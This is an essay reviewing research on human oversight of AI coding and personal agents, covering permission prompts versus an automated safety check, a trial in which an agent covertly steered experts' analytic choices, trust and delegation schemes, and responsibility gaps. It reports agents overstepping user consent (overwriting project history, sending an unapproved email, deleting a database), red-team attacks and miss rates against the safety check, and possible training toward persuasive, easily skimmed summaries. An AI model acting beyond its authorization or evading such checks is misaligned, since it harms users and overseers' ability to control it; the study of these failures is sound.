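The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the software stopped 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. Some of the testers' decline may be because the people who get through 50 prompts are the ones who click fastest.

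The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own code at risk, so they were probably less careful than a developer on a real project. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. These effects could change the 13.6% considerably, but a developer would need to be more than six times as vigilant to match the software.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work.

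Anthropic, which makes the product, published all these figures when it announced that the automated check would become the default. It also advertises that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the software let through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

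### Experts and the coin flip

Developers may find the details in permission prompts tedious, but people might be expected to keep control of choices that call for their expertise. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with Claude Code and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme.

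The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. KIberblick's German report on the study, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), adds that the agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

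The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If the coin flip settled some choices outright and had no effect on the rest, it settled about 72% of all choices, and the analysts matched the agent by chance on half of the remaining 28%. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon it if the agent disagreed than if it agreed.

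A separate coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent preferred. This shifted recommendations by only 17 points, which could be chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The analysts may well have made the final decision themselves, but they used results that the earlier coin flips had already shaped. The misfiled client complaint was a simpler example of this.

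More than half of the analysts later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner notes that asking people how much they relied on AI therefore gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Experts misjudged outside influence long before AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts an experiment in which estate agents' valuations followed a manipulated asking price as closely as students' did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it.

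The analysts did nothing wrong by the standards of their profession, since both options were defensible and the agent gave honest reasons. Following good advice on a close question does one analyst little harm. The danger is greater when hundreds of teams use the same model, because its preferences could then look like a consensus among independent experts. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the researchers give this warning themselves, and that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The group without the agent was small, and the comparison wasn't random. Even so, an organisation could reasonably accept some hidden influence in exchange for far fewer mistakes.

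The study had only 50 participants, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 had started. But a 72-point effect is too large for these weaknesses to explain. The trial doesn't measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, because none of the options was wrong. There is some evidence of this bias among experts in a study described by The Transmitter, in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer help. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers with the help, though six people is a small sample for drawing conclusions about skill.

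### Watching and losing practice

Engineers met these problems in factories long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over if it fails. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

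Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to get a feel for what the plant is doing, which operators used to do by arriving at the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. She may also be out of practice, even though the situation is likely to be unusual and to require more skill than average. Bainbridge worried that later generations of supervisors would never acquire the skills that the first generation had gained from years of manual work.

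*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of skill loss. It covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths, and counts only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

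The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. It also does not show how well the doctors did with the software on, and trials have generally found that such software raises detection. But the result fits Bainbridge's prediction, and it matters for oversight because a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided is also less able to notice when the software misses one.

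### When a pair does worse than one

A person and a system often do no better together than the better of the two would alone, although they should if they catch different mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

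A person and an AI together tended to outperform either one alone when the person was the better judge, probably because such people could tell when to follow the AI. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Pairs also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions. Most of the experiments involved short tasks with older AI, so the figures are a poor guide to a year of work with a current agent. Still, the pattern is discouraging for any plan to have people approve the decisions of a system that is better than they are.

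Much depends on how the person's judgment and the software's are combined. In Anthropic's tester experiment, if either party could stop a command, the pair would stop 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. If the tester could lift any block and behaved as before, the pair would stop only the 143 that testers refused. A warning from the software would presumably make people more careful, so the real figure would be somewhere in between. A final say that lets the person stop an action therefore adds a little safety but causes more interruptions, while one that lets them allow a blocked action can remove most of the protection the software provides.

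The experiment also shows that the testers added little. They refused about 15% of the commands the software blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on just six cases, but it suggests that the commands the software misses are also hard for people to catch.

### Redesigning the overseer's job

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make human oversight worse, which it summarises as "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal. The agent produces more material than she can follow, and its requests train her to approve quickly. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the skills she would need to judge it.

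They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could produce agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which users would then check even less. This could happen without any ill intent from developers, because approvals would no longer reliably indicate good work. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

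Their remedies fall into several groups:

- **Friction:** the user writes down her own view before she sees the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
- **Fewer and better decisions:** the agent acts alone within set limits and presents related actions as one batch, after software has checked whatever needs no judgment.
- **Tests of attention:** the organisation plants known errors to see whether the user catches them, or tracks whether she spends less time on each review.
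- **Practice and rest:** the user regularly does the task without AI, takes enforced breaks and swaps roles with colleagues.
- **Incentives:** whoever approves the work has the expertise to judge it and gains nothing from letting it through.

The evidence supports some of these measures better than others. Breaks and rotation fit both the vigilance research and the decline over Anthropic's sessions. Writing down one's view first seems less reliable than it sounds, since many analysts in the coin-flip trial gave up positions they had already taken. It would at least leave a record of the change for an auditor to examine.

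Planted errors are the most direct test, but Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a system fail more often just to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. An organisation could reduce that risk by telling users that it plants errors and revealing each one straight away. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) warn in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that training, procedures and better design can make a problem worse. If users had to answer a question before each approval, they could easily start clicking through it without thinking.

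Mitchell and colleagues' claim that people oversee agents badly is well supported. Their stronger claim, that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, has less support. Much of their evidence comes from people who write or learn with chatbots, or from developers' own accounts of their work. The tester experiment found that attention declined within a session, but a night's sleep might restore it. The colonoscopy study comes closest to showing a lasting loss of ability, but those doctors were using a detection aid rather than supervising an agent.

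### Reviewing plans and exceptions

People with the final say may be checking the wrong things. They could review plans and unusual cases, and leave individual actions to software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people already divide the work roughly this way. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

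Exceptions are easier to review because more of them are dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A person who approves each one has to find one danger in every thousand prompts. Software could instead check the actions first and pass on only those it blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a check that caught 89% of the dangerous actions would block about 49 actions in total, 9 of them dangerous. Someone who reviewed only those would find a real danger in nearly one case out of five, which gives her a reason to keep reading.

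The person with the final say can review an action afterwards if she can reverse it. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss steps in only if leaving the work in place would be worse than undoing it. Claude Code's automatic mode similarly edits a project's own files without asking, because the developer can inspect and undo the edits later. Reviewing afterwards wouldn't suit an email to a client or the publication of private data.

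Reviewing plans has weaknesses too. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but they may reject a plan because they want a different feature, without having looked for risks. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The Waypoint study found that the finished work can leave out part of an accepted plan and still pass its tests. The analysts in the coin-flip trial were making the kind of high-level choices that this division of labour reserves for people.

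Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system has stopped working, and that difficulty remains. Anthropic tested the earlier version of its check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The developers hide the agent's explanations from the check so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. This removes one way for the agent and the check to make the same mistake, but the same company still builds both.

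Reading a sample of approved actions would be a poor way to find such failures. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the check misses 11% of those, only about one approved action in 9,000 is dangerous. An auditor who read 1,000 at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one. Planting 100 dangerous actions would measure the miss rate to within about six percentage points, and because the check is automated, there is no human reviewer to resent the test.

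Planted cases can only represent dangers that somebody has thought of, so it helps to have outsiders design them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic cases. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo attacked it again with cases Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Willison describes an attack that he thinks no version of the check could stop, in which a harmless-looking instruction to run a project's tests first installs a malicious program. He therefore prefers to limit what an agent can reach, so that a missed command does less damage.

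People remain the last resort. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking its user. She then gets the cases that neither the agent nor the check could resolve, after hours without being asked anything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and those who do so regularly will be better prepared when the prompts return.

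## How trust and permission change over time

How often those prompts return depends on what the user has already permitted, and people tend to permit more as they come to trust a system. Permissions stay in force until somebody withdraws them, even though trust can change in a minute. For example, a user may lose trust in her calendar assistant on Monday and still have it declining invitations for her on Friday.

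### How trust grows, breaks and recovers

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a widely used account of calibrated trust. People often cannot fully understand the automation they use, so trust guides how much they rely on it. Their trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, where people rely on the system when they shouldn't, and too little leads to disuse, where they reject abilities it has. A user who lets an automated assistant answer legal letters because it books lunches well is misusing it. If she still rechecks every lunch booking after a thousand correct ones, she is close to disuse.

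Trust has to match the automation's reliability from moment to moment. Drivers, for example, should trust their car's automation less while it is failing and more once it works again. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of such temporary failures, describes the usual theory as a feedback loop in which people adjust their trust to the automation's behaviour, but notes that the theory doesn't specify how long this takes. The loop can also stall if people stop using a system and so don't see it improve, or stop checking it and so miss its small errors.

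According to *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, workers tend to start with too much trust in automation and lose it when the system disappoints them. *The Development of Overtrust* tracked trust through a simulated 28-day jungle trip, during which participants relied on a robot to feed a pet. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average trust was 5.0 at the start and 7.2, 7.5 and 7.8 after the first, second and third weeks. The robot malfunctioned in the fourth week, and trust fell to 3.4. Most of the gain came in the first week, and the malfunction left trust below its starting level. The drop wasn't necessarily an overreaction, since a robot that malfunctions one week in four is too unreliable to feed a pet.

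Rebuilding trust is harder than building it because trust can fall below its starting level and the failure leaves bad feelings, as *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* explains. Explanations seem to help. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot broke the trust of 38 people and explained itself to half of them. By the end, average trust had recovered to 7.89 among those who received an explanation and 6.21 among those who didn't. But explaining a fault doesn't fix it, and if the fault remains, a quick recovery makes trust less accurate.

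*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment with construction-style tasks in which participants who were optimistic about robots accepted a single error as normal, while pessimists wanted to see the robot correct it, not just apologize. Two errors made people less willing to give the robot work. The paper suggests that a robot should respond to errors by switching to a mode in which it asks for confirmation.

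Ratings are an imperfect measure of trust because they can change when reliability doesn't. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles with help from a program that always found the shortest solution. The help came either on request or automatically after a pause, the length of which participants chose. Participants performed similarly either way, but rated the AI more highly when the help came automatically. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) uses a behavioural measure, counting how often one AI agent skips checking another's work when each check uses resources. The more capable models cut their checks on a proven partner by roughly 60–85%. After a failure, their trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and several failures close together did more lasting damage than the same number spread out.

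### What experienced users permit

The most detailed evidence of how permission changes comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

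The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th-percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain it. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

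Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But the figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who keep using an agent may have been more permissive from the start. Suppose cautious users skip approvals in 10% of sessions, bold users skip them in 45%, and nobody changes. If 70% of new users are cautious, new users skip approvals in an average of 20.5% of sessions. If only 10% of those who reach 750 sessions are cautious, the average for that group is 41.5%, which matches the reported rise even though nobody has learned to trust the agent.

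Such selection is probably strong here, because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Following the same people over time would separate the two explanations.

New users started with manual approval by default, so part of the increase may just be people finding the option they wanted all along. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities, and adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

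Even if users do move to monitoring, their interruptions don't show that they would notice a dangerous action. Users who interrupted were clearly following the work, but mostly to steer it. Their most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%).

Later data show that permissions kept widening. Anthropic reported that by the summer of 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share who had written a standing rule for such commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Since the automated check became the default for many new sessions in August, a new user's settings no longer show how much she would choose to approve by hand. OpenAI's figures on how many agents people run at once don't show whether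 supervision is declining either, since people can run more agents without supervising each one less.

Anthropic also sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an outside estimate that one of its models could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That success rate is a weak argument for less supervision, and Anthropic warns that the estimate isn't directly comparable to the turn lengths it measured.

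### Regret after a successful task

People can also regret a permission when nothing has gone wrong. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send email. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
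|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 objected. One had told it to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts that the agent did the work well but wishes it hadn't acted without her authorization. They attribute the regret to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else, because the assignment check had higher stakes and caused no such reaction. But in that task the agent only identified the right file, and the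 student decided whether to submit it.

The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. The sessions lasted about 45 minutes, which is too short to show whether the regret fades with use. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a test that could separate the two causes. Participants read logs of a simulated week in which the agent always does its work correctly but sometimes oversteps the user's approval preferences. They rate their trust on days 2, 4 and 7.

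Even with these limits, the study supports granting permission by type of action instead of for the agent as a whole, because the same students who wanted to approve the email were happy for the agent to search their files.

### How many clean runs are enough

An assistant's record could justify a wider mandate, but a clean record proves less than people tend to think. Suppose the assistant fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

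(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 5 days |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8 years |

Fifty faultless reschedulings are therefore consistent with a failure rate of almost one in 17. To claim a rate below one in a thousand, the user needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs with one failure. Even an assistant that fails on average once in 2,000 runs, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

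The calculation assumes that the user notices every failure. If she catches only one in seven, roughly the rate at which the paid testers stopped dangerous commands, 3,000 apparently clean runs support a bound of 0.7% instead of 0.1%. It also assumes that the runs are independent, and moving the same weekly check-in 3,000 times is closer to repeating one test than to running 3,000 different ones.

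A new model version weakens the inference further, because the old record belongs to a different system. If the developer replaces the model every two months, the assistant completes only about 600 runs per version, and the bound never falls below 0.5%. The user can assume that the new version is at least as good, and it often will be, but then she is relying on an assumption rather than the record. Pooling runs from thousands of users would provide enough data, though a record from other people's calendars may not apply to hers.

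A new task has the same effect even if the software hasn't changed, since success with check-ins is weak evidence about client meetings. Rare, severe harm is the hardest to rule out from a track record. Suppose each meeting the assistant handles saves the user five minutes, and losing a client is as bad for her as losing 1,000 hours. One lost client then cancels the benefit of 12,000 meetings. To show that the assistant loses clients less often than that, she would need 36,000 meetings without losing one, which would take almost ten years. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) states the same concern as a rule: the system may act alone only if it is likely enough to be within its authorization, and the required probability rises with the severity of the action.

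Employers trust new employees without first seeing 3,000 clean runs. But Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, observes that supervision, professional duties and the fear of losing a job also restrain employees, and that these don't transfer directly to software. People can also use other evidence about an agent, such as outside tests and planted errors. The rule of three accounts only for the agent's record of runs.

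### Authority that follows current evidence

Shajari's proposal, published in November 2026, is to treat an agent's authority as something to recalculate whenever a relevant condition changes. The calculation has five inputs:

- the ceiling, which is the most that the user or organisation has said the agent may do
- the current state of the agent and its surroundings
- the evidence that is valid and applies to that state
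- the claims that this evidence supports, such as that the agent can trade safely by itself
- the policy that determines how much authority those claims justify.

In simplified notation, the rule is

current authority = *F*(ceiling, state, evidence, claims, policy), with current authority ≤ ceiling.

Evidence about a system can remain valid but no longer apply after the system changes. If the calendar assistant gets a new model, its record of 3,000 clean runs is still accurate, but it may not apply to the new model. Unless other evidence supports the same claim of reliability, the policy can return the assistant to only proposing changes until it has a new record.

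An agent's permission may be withdrawn for several reasons. The agent may have a new model, memory, skill or tool. A data source or security control may fail, conditions may move outside those in which the agent was tested, or the agent may start to behave erratically. The evidence supporting the permission may expire. The user can also change the policy or lower the limit on the agent's authority directly.

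A separate check then permits, denies, holds or escalates each proposed action. Every change in authority gets a new version number, and an action approved under an old number has to go through authorization again. Without this version check, if the assistant queued a message to a client for the morning and the user withdrew its permission overnight, the message could still go out.

Shajari tested the idea in an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In normal markets, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself, under a ceiling of $30,000. When the market entered a condition that the agent's evidence didn't cover, it could only propose practice orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. The original limit came back when the market returned to normal, although the agent itself hadn't changed. In other tests, the software reduced the agent's authority after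 a change of model, ignored a change in a dashboard's colour theme, and stopped an outdated order before it reached the broker, all as expected.

These tests show only that the software follows its rules. The experiment changed the market condition directly, so it doesn't show whether a real monitor would detect unusual market conditions. If the monitor missed a change, the agent would keep its old authority. The tests also covered only cutting an agent's authority and then restoring it to the previous limit. Nobody has yet tested the harder question of whether the system can safely give an agent more authority as its record grows.

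The main weakness of *F* is that it does not specify how much evidence is enough. In one test, two policies received the same evidence after the market changed. The stricter one allowed no live trading, while the looser one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. This flexibility is deliberate, because people accept different levels of risk, but someone still has to choose the threshold. The framework usefully makes that choice explicit and enforces it, but it cannot show that the choice is good.

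### Other schemes for graded delegation

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a similar ceiling that only the user can raise. Below it, authority can shrink at any time but can grow only on evidence specified in advance. The user's original grant also lists the kinds of change to the agent that leave it valid. If the agent changes in any other way, the system suspends the whole grant, even if the next action is harmless. A change of task can also count. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to releasing it needs more authority, although its model and tools are the same.

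Zhang and Zhang give two good reasons why an agent's track record should never raise the ceiling on what it is allowed to do. The agent often produces the evidence itself, for example by passing tests or writing logs, so it would be helping to justify its own increase in authority. A competent agent may also still follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. They prove that no change in the agent can push its effects past the ceiling, provided that a monitor outside its control checks every action and correctly identifies what the action could do. The second condition is hard to meet, and the proof doesn't show that the user wants the actions that fall below the ceiling.

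*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets rules for moving an agent between levels like those in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), separately for each skill. The agent first observes, then produces isolated drafts, then produces drafts that need approval, and finally works alone. Demotion is automatic, but after the observation stage, promotion requires that people correct the agent's work less often than they did three review periods earlier, that the correction rate is below a set limit, and that a person authorizes the step. If the organisation has a validated quality score, the agent must also pass that.

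By a literal reading of the first condition, an agent that never needed a correction could never be promoted, because its record could not improve. Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors to find out. The problem gets worse at the top level, where the agent has the most freedom and people step in only for exceptions, so there are fewer corrections to reveal a decline in its performance. Weber and Taneja's pilot used a language model to judge the quality of written answers and didn't test whether the promotions were right.

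| Scheme | What widens authority | What narrows it | What has been shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shajari | Current evidence that satisfies the policy | Evidence that expires or no longer applies | Cuts and recovery in simulated trading |
| Zhang and Zhang | Evidence specified in the grant | Any proposed reduction, or a change the grant doesn't cover | A proof that effects stay below the ceiling |
| Weber and Taneja | Fewer corrections and a person's consent | Too many corrections or unfamiliar inputs | Better-rated answers in a small pilot |

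Other proposals are less specific. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends that organisations reduce direct human participation in stages as an agent proves reliable, while keeping monitoring and the ability to undo actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a circuit breaker that cancels permissions throughout a chain of agents if one agent's reputation suddenly drops. This is sensible if that agent is compromised, but it could also stop the other agents halfway through their work. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) want developers to write down, before they build the system, what it may do at each tier and how control returns to people. They also want the team to justify using an agent when something simpler might do.

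### Taking permission back

A common worry is that permission is easier to extend than to withdraw. This may be true when users don't see failures. In the trust experiments, people did see them, and they lost confidence within a week and became reluctant to delegate after two errors. A user who has stopped reviewing her assistant's work may have no reason to lose trust in it, so she would leave its permissions as they are.

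Software design can add to this. One click on "don't ask again" grants a permission indefinitely, and nothing later prompts the user to reconsider. Even Claude Code's automated check suspends a user's broadest standing rules only while it is running. The rules stay in her settings and apply again when she switches to another mode. A rule she wrote in a hurry in March could therefore take effect in November, after she has forgotten it.

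Withdrawing permissions automatically and expanding them only by deliberate decision would correct this imbalance. Shajari suggests that demotion may need to be faster than promotion, with a waiting period to keep authority from repeatedly rising and falling. Permissions could also expire. If the assistant's permission to move client meetings lapsed every three months, the user would have to decide whether to renew it only four times a year, so she could take each decision seriously and review a sample of the assistant's recent work each time.

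However, withdrawing permission quickly has drawbacks. If any failure leads to demotion, an agent that fails once in 2,000 runs has about a 78% chance of being demoted within 3,000 runs, even though it is more reliable than required. Each demotion sends work back to a person who may be busy or out of practice. The response should therefore depend on the kind of failure. If the assistant moves a check-in to the wrong hour, the user can correct it and carry on. If it writes to a client without permission, it should immediately lose the ability to write to clients, but it can keep booking lunches.

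## Who is responsible for the outcome

If an assistant sends a client an unauthorised message and the client leaves as a result, taking away its permission to write to clients prevents another such message, but somebody still has to explain the loss and may deserve blame for it. On the usual view, a person is to blame for a harm only if she knew, or was careless in not knowing, that her conduct could lead to it, and had enough control to prevent it. Both conditions can be met some time before the harm. A driver who falls asleep has no control when the car leaves the road, but he is to blame if he knew he was exhausted when he set out.

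### How repeated revision separates knowledge from control

When a person and a system revise a decision over several months, knowledge and control can end up with different parties. The calendar assistant might lose a client in this way:

| Month | Event | What the user knew | What she could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | She tells the assistant to free any day on which her father has a hospital appointment | Her reason for the rule, but not which meetings it would affect | The rule |
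| April | The assistant proposes to treat clients who have rescheduled before as flexible, and she approves between two calls | The headline of the proposal | The proposal |
| May | The developer installs a new model, which interprets "flexible" more broadly | Nothing | Nothing, in practice |
| June | The hospital changes a date, and the assistant moves a meeting for which the client has already flown in | Nothing, because she is on a plane | Nothing |

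The user had control in March and April, when she couldn't have foreseen this client's flight. By the time she learned of the problem, she could no longer prevent it. The developer knew about the new model but not about the client. The assistant had the relevant facts in June and took the action, but a program cannot feel guilt or make amends, so blaming it achieves little.

People may still be at fault here. The user could have read the April proposal properly, and the developer could have tested how the new model applied existing rules. But each of these faults is small compared with the loss of a client, and every further revision makes each contribution to the outcome smaller.

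### Matthias's gap and three others

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn cannot, even in principle, predict what those machines will do, so nobody can fairly hold them responsible for it. He concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

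One weakness of this argument is that people can know a machine is unpredictable and use it anyway. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. This answers Matthias where using the machine was reckless, but not where people took reasonable precautions and the machine still did something nobody expected.

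Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How a gap can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | A car crash that nobody involved could have predicted or prevented individually |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis |
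| Public accountability | Explaining official decisions to the public | A contractor can't or won't say why its welfare software failed |
| Active responsibility | Recognising and fulfilling a duty to prevent harm | A manager considers only the benefits of a product |

Responsibility gaps also arise without learning machines. Large bureaucracies have long produced harms to which many people contributed but for which no individual was clearly to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Software adds more contributors and makes their reasoning harder to follow. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the whole concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower concepts, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

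### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. Blame is only one way of holding someone responsible. After a harm, people can also demand an explanation, require the operator to put things right, or restrict the system. None of this requires anyone to have predicted the outcome. Tigard's reply works well for accountability, since the user can explain her April approval to the client whether or not she deserves blame. It works less well for culpability, because if a machine kills someone, the family may want to know who wronged them, and a promise to correct the software doesn't tell them.

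In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs accepts that gaps may occur but argues that those who worry about them need to say more precisely when a gap arises and why it would be bad. Königs examines the fear of harmful consequences and the concern that gaps would violate the rules of war, and finds neither convincing. Simpson and Müller argued similarly in 2016. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and that society accepts that nobody is to blame as long as the risk was low and fairly shared.

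Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that the comparison with bridges assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have established standards of reasonable care for bridges, whereas people still disagree about the standards for learning systems. Leaving those standards to technical experts could also let the experts decide when they themselves are blameless. They worry that people who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful. This last point seems the best answer to Königs, although it is an empirical claim and they offer no measurements for it.

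Nyholm (2018) instead argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that even if an automated car acts as a kind of agent, it does so in a collaboration that people start, supervise and can stop. The people who direct the collaboration can be held responsible for what the car does, much as a supervisor can for what an apprentice does. The responsible party may be a driver who has to watch the road, or the manufacturer if it monitors and updates the car. The argument is persuasive when someone is actively directing the system. Its implications for the June cancellation are less clear, because the user directed the assistant in general but not in that decision, and the developer had changed how the assistant interpreted her instructions.

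### Recent work on agents

According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), calling AI "agentic" wrongly suggests that responsibility has moved to the machine. An agent acts on authority that people delegated to it, and a longer delay before anyone checks its work doesn't change who is accountable. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) object similarly to the word "autonomous". If an agent deletes a company's live database, calling this autonomous behaviour sounds like an explanation, but it diverts attention from whoever gave the agent permission to delete databases.

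They still see a real problem, because no single person controls the whole chain of events, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing norms assume that humans take decisions one after another. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for agents could be spread too thinly to have any force. It also raises the possibility that people will go on relying on an agent after its owner has gone. Delegated authority is hard to apply in that case, because the person who delegated it is no longer there to be held responsible.

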